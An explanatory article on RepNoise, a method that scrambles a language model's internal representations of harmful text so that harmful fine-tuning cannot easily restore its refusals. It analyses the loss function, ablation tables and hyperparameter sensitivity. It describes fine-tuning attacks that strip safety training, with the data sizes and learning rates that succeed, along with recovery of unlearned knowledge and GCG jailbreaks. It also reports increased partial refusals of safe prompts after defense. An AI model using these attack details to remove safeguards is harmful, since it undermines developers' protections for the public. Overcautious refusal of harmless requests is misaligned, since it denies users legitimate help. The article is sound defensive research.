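# Representation noising: scrambling a language model's internal representations of harmful text so that fine-tuning cannot easily restore them

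## What fine-tuning undoes, and what a representation-level defense tries to change

Representation noising is a way of preparing a language model for publication so that other people cannot easily retrain it for harmful purposes. It mainly concerns open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to run and modify. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests before releasing them. But anyone who downloads the parameters can continue the training on their own examples, and a modest number of harmful ones is often enough to make the model stop refusing. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning. Representation noising changes what the network computes internally when it processes harmful text, and aims to leave little there that an attacker's training could use.

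The name comes from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, who presented the RepNoise method in *Representation Noising* (2024). They were also concerned about closed models, since weights can be stolen and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A related line of work goes back to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), in which Li, Pan and colleagues wanted to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from a model altogether. Both groups intervene on the model's activations, but they measure success differently.

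### From tokens to activations

One example in Rosati and colleagues' training data pairs the question "Have any tips on how to pick pocket someone?" with two answers. One begins "I can't satisfy your request, I'm just an AI", and the other begins "Here are some tips on how to pick pocket someone".

A language model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), every layer makes two additions to each vector. The attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions and adds it in; the feed-forward block then transforms each position on its own and adds the result. Writing $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$:

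$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

These vectors are called the model's activations or representations, and I use the two words interchangeably here. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model of the common Llama design with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. In such a model, each token of the pickpocketing question produces 32 × 4,096, or about 131,000, numbers. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

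Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole question. There, the model gives some probability to "I" and some to "Here" as the next token. It then adds the chosen token to its input, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from that token.

### What the attacker's training changes

The attacker collects harmful questions $X$ with compliant answers $Y$ and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Each training step runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the wanted answers, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token. Suppose the model gives "Here" a probability of 0.001 after the pickpocketing question. The loss on that token is about 6.9. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The training program calculates how the loss would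 respond to a small change in each parameter (the gradient) and moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. It matters a good deal later on, because an attacker can choose it freely.

*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) summarizes a well-known result by Qi and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 harmful examples produced attack success rates above 90% while preserving general language ability. Rosati and colleagues saw a much weaker effect when they tried 100 examples on Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. Its harmfulness score (explained below) rose only from 0.04 to 0.06. They suspect a difference in the data, since Qi and colleagues had not released their harmful samples. With 1,000 examples and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, the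 score rose from 0.05 to 0.47, and with 10,000 examples it reached 0.74. The amount of training an attack needs therefore depends on the model, the data and how harmfulness is measured, but one pass over 10,000 short answers still takes far less compute than training a model from scratch.

The usual explanation is that safety training leaves the harmful skill in the network and blocks only its expression. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the view that safety fine-tuning acts as a suppressive "wrapper" around existing capabilities. On this account, the model already learned about picking pockets during pretraining, so the attacker mainly has to make the compliant opening more likely than the refusal.

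Some of the better evidence that chat models retain the ability to give harmful answers comes from fine-tuning them on harmless data. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers fine-tuned chat models on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended with a harmfulness score of 0.300 on the study's own scale. When the researchers repeated the training on a copy without the weights they associate with harmful answers, the score was only 0.036. Removing those weights should not have made such a difference if the ability were not already stored in the model. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where pruning lowered the score from 0.224 to 0.153, so either the pruning missed a good part of the mechanism or the mechanism is less compact in that model.

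*DataShield* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals by raising a model's general readiness to comply. It distinguishes two directions in activation space, one that separates harmful questions from harmless ones and one that separates compliant answers from refusals. Fine-tuning could push the model along the compliance direction and leave the harmfulness direction intact. The model would then still represent the pickpocketing question as harmful but answer it anyway.

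A model that never learned a harmful skill seems much harder to attack through fine-tuning. The interpretability survey cites 6.9-billion-parameter models with safety measures built into pretraining, which resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Most developers do not want to repeat pretraining. A representation-level defense is meant to bring an existing model closer to one that never learned the skill, by damaging the internal structure that an attacker would otherwise reuse.

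### One chance to act, and four conditions

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can use all three kinds, for instance by constraining the parameter updates or repairing the model afterwards. A developer who publishes the weights can use only the first kind. After release, the attacker chooses the data, learning rate, optimizer and number of steps, and can discard any safeguard that needs the attacker's cooperation. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls the pre-release approach model immunization and includes both RepNoise and RMU, the WMDP group's later method, in this category.

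Rosati and several of his co-authors had set out what such a defense must achieve in an earlier paper, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). They assume an attacker with enough harmful data but a limited computing budget, too small to train a comparable model from scratch. Let $M_{\theta[t]}$ be the undefended model after $t$ steps of further training and $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ the defended one. A metric $g$ measures harmfulness, $f$ measures useful capability, and $\phi$ is the highest harmfulness the defender will accept. (The earlier paper uses $f$ and $g$ the other way round; the letters here follow the RepNoise paper.)

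The first condition is resistance. In its strong form the defended model never crosses the threshold, however many steps the attacker takes:

$$g(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for all } t$$

Weak resistance asks only that crossing it should cost as many steps as possible. The defender tries to maximize

$$\min\{\,t : g(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) > \phi\,\}$$

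and succeeds if this number exceeds what the attacker can afford. The choice of $\phi$ decides how demanding the test is. The authors recommend the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack, which would be 0.05 in the Llama example. A laxer threshold would require only that the attacked model be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. They see some use for that as an early research goal but would not call it an actual defense.

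Stability means that the defense leaves ordinary performance roughly where it was, on some reference tasks $D_{\text{ref}}$:

$$f(M^*_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx f(M_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}})$$

Without this requirement a ruined model would count as a perfect defense.

Generalization is required because the defender will not have the attacker's data. A model defended using $D_{\text{harm}}$ should also resist an attack that uses a disjoint set $D'_{\text{harm}}$. The paper distinguishes in-domain generalization, where both sets contain the same kind of material, from cross-domain generalization, where the kinds differ. Defending with questions about theft and attacking with questions about animal abuse from the same collection tests in-domain generalization, or at most a mild step outside it. Defending with toxic text and attacking with harmful questions is a harder test.

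Trainability, finally, asks that legitimate users can still adapt the model to harmless data $D_{\text{ok}}$ about as quickly and as well as before:

$$f(M^*_{\theta[t_1]}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx f(M_{\theta[t_2]}, D_{\text{ok}}), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

The earlier paper treats this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune would also be safe from harmful fine-tuning. It still recommends the condition, because people with innocent purposes would otherwise have a reason to break the defense and share the result. A fair test needs a task that the model does badly before training. For example, fine-tuning raises undefended Llama-2-7B-chat's score on converting video-game descriptions into structured data from 0.19 to 0.83, measured by word overlap with the correct output. A defended model should improve by a similar amount.

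*Safety Anchor* (2026) attributes the weakness of existing defenses to parameter redundancy, which is a general objection to the whole approach. A large network can produce the same behavior with many different parameter settings, so if a defense blocks one route to harmful behavior, fine-tuning may find another. This does not prove that every other route takes little training, and weak resistance depends on how much training an attack needs. But a defender cannot infer resistance from having disrupted one internal pathway, and has to test it by running the attacks.

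### Willingness to answer and knowledge to answer with

Someone attacking a refusing model wants it to answer the pickpocketing question at all. Someone attacking an "unlearned" model has to restore the knowledge the defender tried to remove, because without it even a willing model would give a useless answer. The two cases therefore need separate measures.

For willingness, the RepNoise experiments mainly use BeaverTails, a dataset that Ji, Liu and colleagues published in *BeaverTails* (2023). It contains 333,963 labeled entries covering 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, most of them labeled by several people. The labels cover 14 categories of harm, from property crime to terrorism. The questions come from earlier efforts to elicit harmful answers from chatbots, and Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, wrote the answers. Annotators judged each question and answer together,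 which matters for the pickpocketing example because the question looks bad in isolation, but only the answer determines whether the exchange is harmful.

Rosati and colleagues trained a small classifier on these labels. To score a model's harmfulness, they had it answer harmful questions that were not in the training data, ran each question-answer pair through the classifier, and averaged its outputs for the "harmful" label. The score ranges from 0 to 1, but because it averages classifier outputs, 0.74 does not mean that exactly 74% of the answers were harmful. The classifier is decent but imperfect, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.87. The human annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label only about 82% of the time. On 300 questions, the classifier's scores correlated fairly well with a GPT-4-class model's ratings (rank correlation 0.77).

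The harmfulness score doesn't measure helpfulness, which Ji and colleagues had annotators rate separately, so confident but incompetent advice on theft can still score high. A very low score can also come from a broken model. When Rosati and colleagues attacked the undefended Llama model at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, it scored 0.00 because the training had destroyed its ability to write fluent text.

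The standard measure for knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues had specialists write multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, 4,157 of them in one version of the benchmark. The questions avoid the most sensitive material and ask about precursors, neighboring topics or components. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The evaluation counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D gets the highest score from the model as its answer, so a model cannot lower its result just by writing a refusal. Before any unlearning, the open model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity, and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3% and 45.8%. The cybersecurity scores start much closer to chance, which leaves less room for a defense to show an effect.

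Li and colleagues read low scores as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to assist an attack, but they do not read high scores as proof of danger, since making a weapon also requires combining facts into a working sequence of steps. To check this proxy, they held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish, and found that both models scored about the same on these as on the public set, before and after unlearning. This supports the choice of questions but does not settle whether a low score reflects missing or hidden knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues cite mechanistic studies in which many unlearning methods suppressed access to knowledge that fine-tuning could then recover.

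### Where to send the harmful activations

A representation-level defense trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations, while a second part of the training objective protects harmless text. The designer has to decide what the activations for "Here are some tips on how to pick pocket someone" should become instead. There are four main options:

- A noise distribution. RepNoise trains the activations of many harmful answers, taken together, to resemble random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate.
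- One fixed random vector. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, draws a random direction once and pushes the activations of all dangerous text toward the same point along it.
- A direction unlike the original. Here the designer specifies no destination and only penalizes similarity to the activation that the unmodified model would have produced, for example until the two are at right angles.
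- Another concept. In a version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues present a method called CUT, which runs the original model on the statements that it is a novice and that it is an expert at some topic, subtracts the second set of activations from the first, and pushes hazardous text along the difference. They expected this to be more precise than a generic direction, and warned that a badly chosen one could degrade the model in unintended ways.

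## How to train a model with RepNoise

RepNoise fine-tunes a model with a loss that pushes its activations for harmful answers toward Gaussian noise. The defender has to start from a model that already refuses harmful requests, which Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation in their conference slides. When they tried the method on the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, the harmfulness score fell from 0.58 to 0.08, but a fine-tuning attack with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ raised it to 0.63. They abandoned a test with malicious code because the models they tried did not already refuse to write it.

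The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + w_{\text{noise}}\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{MMD}(A_l, G_l) \;-\; w_{\text{ascent}}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ell_{\text{harmful}}^{\,l}\right)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $A_l$ holds the activations of the harmful answers at layer $l$, and $G_l$ is a fresh set of Gaussian samples. MMD, explained below, measures how far apart the two sets are. The term $\ell_{\text{harmful}}^{\,l}$ is the loss on the harmful answers, computed from the activations at layer $l$. Training minimizes the whole expression, so the minus sign before the last term makes the harmful answers less likely.

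This formula follows the algorithm in the appendix of the RepNoise paper. The equations in the main text contain a sign error. They define the ascent term as the negative of the harmful loss and then subtract it, so coding them literally would train the model to give harmful answers.

### Paired batches and the mask

Each training step draws a batch of paired texts like the pickpocketing example, in which one text refuses a harmful question and the other answers it. The algorithm leaves the tokens that both texts share, mainly those of the question, out of the noise and ascent terms.

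No position can attend to later ones, so the question produces exactly the same activations in both texts. The stability term depends on those activations staying intact, because the model must recognize a request for theft to refuse it. Without the mask, the noise term would scramble those activations in the same step.

Because of the mask, the noise term acts only from the position of "Here" onward, so it damages the model's ability to continue a harmful answer that has already started. The model chooses between "I" and "Here" one position earlier, at the end of the question, so only the other two terms can directly influence that choice.

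The pseudocode is also misleading here. It defines the mask as the overlap between the two texts and then multiplies the harmful text by it, which would keep the question and discard the answer. The accompanying explanation makes clear that the mask should do the opposite. Since the answer tokens still have to attend to the question, the sensible implementation is to run the complete harmful text through the network and drop the shared positions only when computing the two losses.

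### Keeping the refusal and raising the loss on the answer

The stability term is the usual language-modeling loss on the harmless text of each pair. In the BeaverTails experiments, this text consists of refusals and other safe answers to the harmful questions. It includes no encyclopedia articles or ordinary conversations, so the loss does not directly protect the model's general knowledge, such as geography. That knowledge apparently survives because a single pass at a low learning rate does little damage to it.

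Training without the stability term can make a model more harmful. Rosati and colleagues tested a baseline that only raised the loss on harmful answers, and its harmfulness score before any attack was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the original model. They added the stability term because maximizing a loss can also damage a model's general command of language.

The ascent term raises the loss on the harmful answers at every layer. Conventional gradient ascent computes the loss only from the model's final output, so a change near the end of the network can raise it while earlier layers still compute the harmful answer much as before. RepNoise therefore multiplies each layer's activations by the unembedding matrix (the output head), as though they came from the last layer, and computes the loss on the harmful answer from the resulting scores. Interpretability researchers use a similar technique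 to see which token ranks highest partway through a model's computation. The scores from earlier layers are rough because the output head was trained only on the final layer's activations.

The algorithm averages the losses over the layers and takes the logarithm of the average. The losses themselves have no upper limit. If the model lowers the probability of "Here" from 0.001 to 0.000001, the loss on that token rises from 6.9 to 13.8, and it can keep growing as the probability approaches zero. Rosati and colleagues found that the ascent term could become so large that it dominated everything else. With the logarithm, each doubling of the average loss adds only 0.69. The logarithm also divides the gradient by the average loss, so the gradient shrinks as the loss grows and the stability term keeps its influence.

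### The noise term

Raising the loss on a harmful answer makes the answer unlikely, but the activations may still encode it. The noise term pushes those activations toward random noise, on the theory that they would then contain little information an attacker could use in training.

In the equations, this term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of harmful activations and a standard Gaussian. Computing it requires the probability density of the activations, but the defender has only samples. The implementation instead uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can be computed directly from samples. Statisticians use MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. It is also differentiable, as *Learning Compact Features via In-Training Representation Alignment* (2023) points out, so it can be reduced through backpropagation.

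MMD relies on a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that is 1 when two points coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. For activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and noise samples $g_1,\dots,g_m$, the squared MMD is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,a_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(g_i,g_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,g_j)$$

This adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. The result is zero if the average similarity is the same between the groups as within each one.

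A one-dimensional example uses the kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$ and two noise samples, −1 and 1. Each sample has a similarity of 1 to itself and $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, to the other, so the average over all four pairs within the noise group is 0.568.

Suppose first that two harmful answers both produce the activation 2. Their average similarity to each other is 1. The similarity is 0.011 between 2 and −1 and 0.607 between 2 and 1, for an average of 0.309. The squared MMD is then 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.309, or about 0.95.

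If the activations are instead −0.9 and 1.1, they are as far apart as the noise samples, so their internal average is again 0.568. The average across the groups is 0.566, and the squared MMD drops to about 0.003, so by this measure the activations already look like noise.

If both activations were 0, they would be at the center of the noise, but the squared MMD would still be about 0.35 because the noise is spread out and the activations are identical. The noise term therefore does not reward the model for collapsing all harmful text onto a single point.

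The width of the kernel becomes a serious issue in a real network. Two independent draws from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions typically lie at a squared distance of about 8,192. The kernel in the example would give them a similarity of $e^{-4096}$, which a computer rounds to zero. Every pair of distinct points would then have the same similarity, and the term would provide no gradient. Rosati and colleagues use a multi-kernel version, which combines Gaussian kernels of several widths so that some of them are sensitive to the distances that occur. They don't list the widths among their settings, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose them. A common approach is to scale them to the average distance between the samples.

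RepNoise uses the output of each layer's feed-forward block before the network adds it to the running vector, written $\text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$ in the previous section. After the addition, the vectors at neighboring layers look much alike, so the part specific to one layer is harder to isolate. In experiments, this choice was more effective than the others tried, such as the output of the attention block.

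### Settings, cost and an ambiguity in the weights

For the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat for one epoch on 10,000 pairs at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. They used the Adam optimizer without weight decay, and a cosine schedule that raises the learning rate over the first 10% of training and then lowers it. The paper gives the batch size as 8 in one place and 4 in another. These are consistent if four pairs count as eight texts, in which case the run had 2,500 steps.

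Training with RepNoise took 1 hour and 52 minutes on four A40 GPUs, at an estimated cost of about 2.80 Canadian dollars. An attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes. Most of the additional time comes from passing each layer's activations through the output head one after another. Memory use peaked at 26.4 GB per GPU, compared with 20.8 GB for the attack.

The paper gives the weights of the noise and ascent terms as $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.001$, but is inconsistent about which letter goes with which term. $\beta$ multiplies the noise term in the appendix algorithm and the discussion of the ablations, but multiplies the ascent term in the main equation and an appendix on probing. The first author has published a model on the sharing site Hugging Face, domenicrosati's *repnoise_beta0.001_2*, whose name confirms the value of $\beta$ but not which term it multiplies.

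The algorithm is probably the better guide, since it describes the implementation. It gives a noise weight of 0.001 and an ascent weight of 1. The ablations fit these weights somewhat better, because removing the ascent term did far more harm than removing the noise term. Still, anyone reproducing the method should check the line in the paper's code that adds up the loss before starting a hyperparameter search.

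If this reading is right, the noise term adds very little to the total loss. The squared MMD with a single kernel of this type cannot exceed 2, so at a weight of 0.001 it adds at most 0.002. A combination of kernels could add a few times as much. By comparison, the logarithm of an average harmful loss of 10 is 2.3. These figures are only a rough guide because training depends on the terms' gradients, not their size, but they are a reason to question how much the noise contributes to the defense.

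### Which parts the defense needs

The authors removed parts of the method one at a time and attacked the resulting models. In their tables, the rows labeled "w/ noise" and "w/ ascent" show the method *without* the named part. According to the text, noise without ascent defended worse than no defense at all, and only the "w/ ascent" row has scores that bad. The table below includes these results and those for different random seeds. Column headings give the attacker's learning rate and number of examples, and the entries are harmfulness scores after the attack.

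| Model | $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $8\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $8\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Full RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Without noise term | 0.08 | – | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Without ascent term | 0.77 | – | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Without mask | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Without layer-by-layer ascent | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
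| Without mask or layer-by-layer ascent | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Full RepNoise, seed 7 | – | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Full RepNoise, seed 17 | – | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The paper concludes that the defense needs the noise, the ascent term, the mask and the layer-by-layer ascent. The seed results weaken part of that conclusion, because the complete method also failed against the strongest attack with seeds 7 and 17, scoring 0.75 and 0.77. The table gives only one run for each ablation, so a high score in the last column could come from a missing component or from an unlucky seed.

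The attack with 1,000 examples at $6\times10^{-5}$ is more informative, because the full method withstood it with all three seeds. Without the mask the score was 0.67, and without layer-by-layer ascent it was 0.55, both well outside the full method's range across seeds. The model without the ascent term failed against an even weaker attack. These three parts seem necessary, at least with the other settings held fixed. However, the results without the mask are erratic, since the unmasked model failed at $6\times10^{-5}$ but scored 0.09 against the same number of examples at a higher learning rate. The authors attribute this instability to the contradictory gradients on the question.

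The evidence for the noise term is the weakest of the four. Without it, the model withstood the mildest attack as well as the full method did. On the harder attacks it scored 0.32 and 0.71, which is worse than the main run but no worse than the full method with seed 17. The noise term may well help, since a tenfold reduction of $\beta$ (which the ablation discussion treats as the noise weight) also ruined the defense. But showing that it helps would require runs with several seeds, with and without the term.

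Applying the ascent at every layer may account for much of the resistance to weak attacks. Rosati and colleagues also tested a simpler "adversarial loss", which combines the stability term with ascent on the final output. It scored 0.26 against the mildest attack in the table, compared with 0.08 for RepNoise without noise.

The number of pairs strongly affects how well the defense works. With 1,000 pairs, the defended model scored 0.28 after the mildest attack and between 0.60 and 0.73 after the stronger ones. With 2,500 pairs, its score stayed around 0.10 until the strongest attack, which raised it to 0.68. With 5,000 pairs, the model withstood that attack too, although the reported score of 0.00 might mean that the attack ruined its fluency. One of the weaker attacks still raised the score to 0.4. The next results show that more passes over the same pairs do not make up for having less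 data.

### How easily the defense fails to take

Rosati and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to its settings. Each of the following changes affects only the defender's training, and the scores come from the same strong attack, 10,000 examples at $8\times10^{-5}$:

- Raising the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$ moved the score after the attack from 0.12 to 0.74.
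- Training for two epochs instead of one gave 0.78.
- Changing $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 gave 0.75. A value of 0.01 gave 0.38, and a value of 4 gave 0.65.

The undefended model scores 0.73 after this attack, so most of these changes left no protection. This failure may not be visible during defense training. Only an attack reliably reveals it, so developers need to run at least one on every candidate setting.

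The main experiment used seed 42, which the authors say they picked at random and did not optimize. The appendix contradicts itself about seed 17. In its table, the defense fails at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$ with only 1,000 examples. But according to the text, the defense held for up to three epochs of attack at that learning rate, and withstood 10,000 examples at every learning rate low enough to leave the model fluent. Either one account is wrong or they describe different runs. If the text is right, seed 17 gives the best defense in the paper; if the table is right, two of the three seeds fail against the strongest attack. The reports of seed 7's failure are consistent, so even if the text is right about seed 17, the result depends on chance.

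The authors suspect that the size of the activations being noised is responsible. At each layer, the activations form a matrix with one row of 4,096 numbers for every token of the answer, so a 100-token answer has about 410,000 numbers per layer. A batch provides only a handful of these matrices for estimating a distribution. The authors suggest first projecting the activations onto a much smaller space, for instance by keeping only the largest singular values, and applying the noise there. They did not test this, but it is a reasonable starting point for improving the method.

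For now, a developer has to search for good hyperparameters. The paper's grid included five values of $\alpha$, six of $\beta$, seven learning rates and three numbers of epochs. A full sweep has 630 combinations and would take more than 1,100 hours on the same four GPUs even if every run lasted only one epoch. Since $\alpha$ made little difference, fixing it would cut the number of combinations to 126. That is feasible for a model with 7 billion parameters, but it still takes far more compute than a single run.

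The best settings depend on the model and the dataset. The authors found that a learning rate of $1\times10^{-3}$ worked best for Llama-2-13B-chat and the Qwen 1.5 models, which is fifty times the value for the 7-billion-parameter Llama. For a small dataset of toxic text, they used four epochs and set $\beta$ to 4, a value that failed on BeaverTails.

This search compared settings by their scores after the attack at $8\times10^{-5}$ with 10,000 examples, which also appears in the main results. The 0.12 is therefore the best score from that search, and is probably somewhat optimistic as an estimate of how well the recipe works in general. The defense also trained on the same examples that the attacker used. A fairer procedure would choose the settings with one group of attacks and report the results on another, over several seeds. In an independent re-evaluation, Qi, Wei and colleagues found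 that small changes to the test setup drastically changed the results for RepNoise.

### Side effects

When the training works, it leaves most of the model's abilities in place. On seven standard benchmarks, no score changed by more than 0.02. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.45. The largest drop was from 0.74 to 0.72 on ARC, a set of school science questions.

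The defended model also remains trainable for harmless purposes. On the video-game task from the previous section, it improved from 0.20 to 0.83, almost exactly as the undefended model did. On four other tasks that convert text into structured data, the two models' final scores were within 0.01 of each other. But all five tasks are of one narrow type and far removed from the harmful questions. A legitimate user training a content moderator, which has to process harmful text, might get worse results.

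RepNoise had little effect on the model's other safety properties. The model's scores on a set of social bias tests did not change significantly. The authors also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals without retraining it. GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request, succeeded in 5% of cases, compared with 11% without RepNoise. This difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only 64 test cases. The authors present RepNoise as a supplement to defenses against jailbreaks.

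The clearest side effect of RepNoise is that the model became less willing to answer harmless questions. The XSTest benchmark includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb. The original model fully answered 88% of these prompts, and the defended model 71%. Outright refusals rose only from 8% to 11%, while partial refusals, which mix an answer with objections, rose from 4% to 17%. The authors call the increase in refusals small but significant. Losing full answers to about one in six of these questions is a noticeable loss for users.

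The exact size of the effect is uncertain. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, but the published percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 250. They match 133 full answers out of 151 for the original model and 95 out of 133 for the defended one. The authors seem to have scored only some of the prompts, possibly different ones for each model.

The stability data is a likely cause of the lost compliance. Every harmless text used during the defense is a safe answer to a harmful question, and usually a refusal, so the model gets no training on harmless questions that contain alarming words. Adding such questions with helpful answers might recover some of the compliance. They would need a separate term in the loss because they have no harmful counterpart to pair with. Rosati and colleagues did not try this.

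## The argument that noised representations are slow to relearn

RepNoise makes a model's activations on harmful text resemble noise, but an attacker retrains the model's weights. Rosati and colleagues therefore have to explain why a model with noise-like activations should take more training to become harmful again. They use information theory to define what the noise is supposed to remove, and a model of fine-tuning from statistical physics to argue that removing it lengthens an attack.

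### How much an activation reveals

The entropy of a random variable measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(X)]$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a harmful text $X$ is equally likely to be any of four texts, each has probability 1/4 and the entropy is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

Let $Z$ be the activations the network computes for the text. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about the text that remains for someone who has seen the activations. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

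$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

If the network gives each of the four texts its own code, the code identifies the text, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the texts share two codes, with two texts to each, it is 1 bit. If all four share a single code, an observer who sees the code learns nothing about which text produced it, and the mutual information is zero.

A code can also vary without carrying information. A network that ignored the text and picked one of the four codes at random would have 2 bits of entropy in $Z$ but no mutual information between $Z$ and $X$. RepNoise aims for the same result in the harmful activations, which should vary as much as Gaussian noise does, but independently of the text.

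The argument also uses an equivalent formula based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over draws from $p$, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]$$

The divergence compares the activations for one text with the activations over all texts. With four separate codes, a given text produces its code with probability 1, while the code's overall probability is 1/4, so the divergence is again 2 bits.

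### From activations to the next token

Drawing on information bottleneck theory, Rosati and colleagues describe a language model as a chain, $X \to Z \to Y$, in which an encoder turns the text so far ($X$) into activations ($Z$) and a decoder uses those to predict the next token ($Y$). According to *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020), the bottleneck objective favors a representation that keeps as little information about $X$ as possible while capturing as much as possible about $Y$. That goal is sensible for harmless text, but Rosati and colleagues want the activations for harmful text to lose the information about $Y$ too.

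The data processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. In the chain above, it gives

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

so the model's output cannot reflect more of the text than the activations carry. The same rule limits what the activations can reveal about the token that actually comes next. The network computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, which means that $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Z)$.

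In the example, let two of the texts be about picking pockets and continue with "wallet", and let the other two be about forgery and continue with "signature". The next token then has 1 bit of entropy. Four separate codes determine it completely, and a good decoder could bring its loss to zero. With one shared code, no decoder can do better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used in training. More generally, the lowest average loss any decoder can reach is

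$$H(Y \mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Z;Y)$$

"Removing information" in the RepNoise paper means reducing $I(Z;Y)$ on harmful text. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that such removal can guarantee slow relearning. They call the removal complete when $I(Z;Y)$ is zero, which means that no decoder can use the activations to do better than guessing from the overall label frequencies. This is much stricter than requiring a high loss from the model's own output head, because a different decoder might still predict the labels from the activations when that loss is high.

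### Fine-tuning as a random path

None of this involves training time, so Rosati and colleagues turned to research on transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task learns another. In *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018), Achille, Mbeng and Soatto wanted to predict when this would succeed. Similarity between the tasks is not always enough. A companion paper, *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks* (2019), cites experiments in which a network trained on one task could not learn another, even though the two were close by most measures. Achille and colleagues therefore modeled the path training takes between the tasks as well as the distance.

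Because each training batch is a random sample, its gradient is only a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. The weights move downhill with random jolts along the way. For small steps, Achille and colleagues approximate the motion by

$$\dot\theta = -\nabla U(\theta) + \sqrt{2D}\,n(t)$$

Here $\dot\theta$ is the velocity of the weights, $U$ is the training loss plus a penalty on large weights, and $n(t)$ is random noise. (Their paper omits the minus sign here, but the later formulas require it.) The constant $D$ sets the strength of the noise and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

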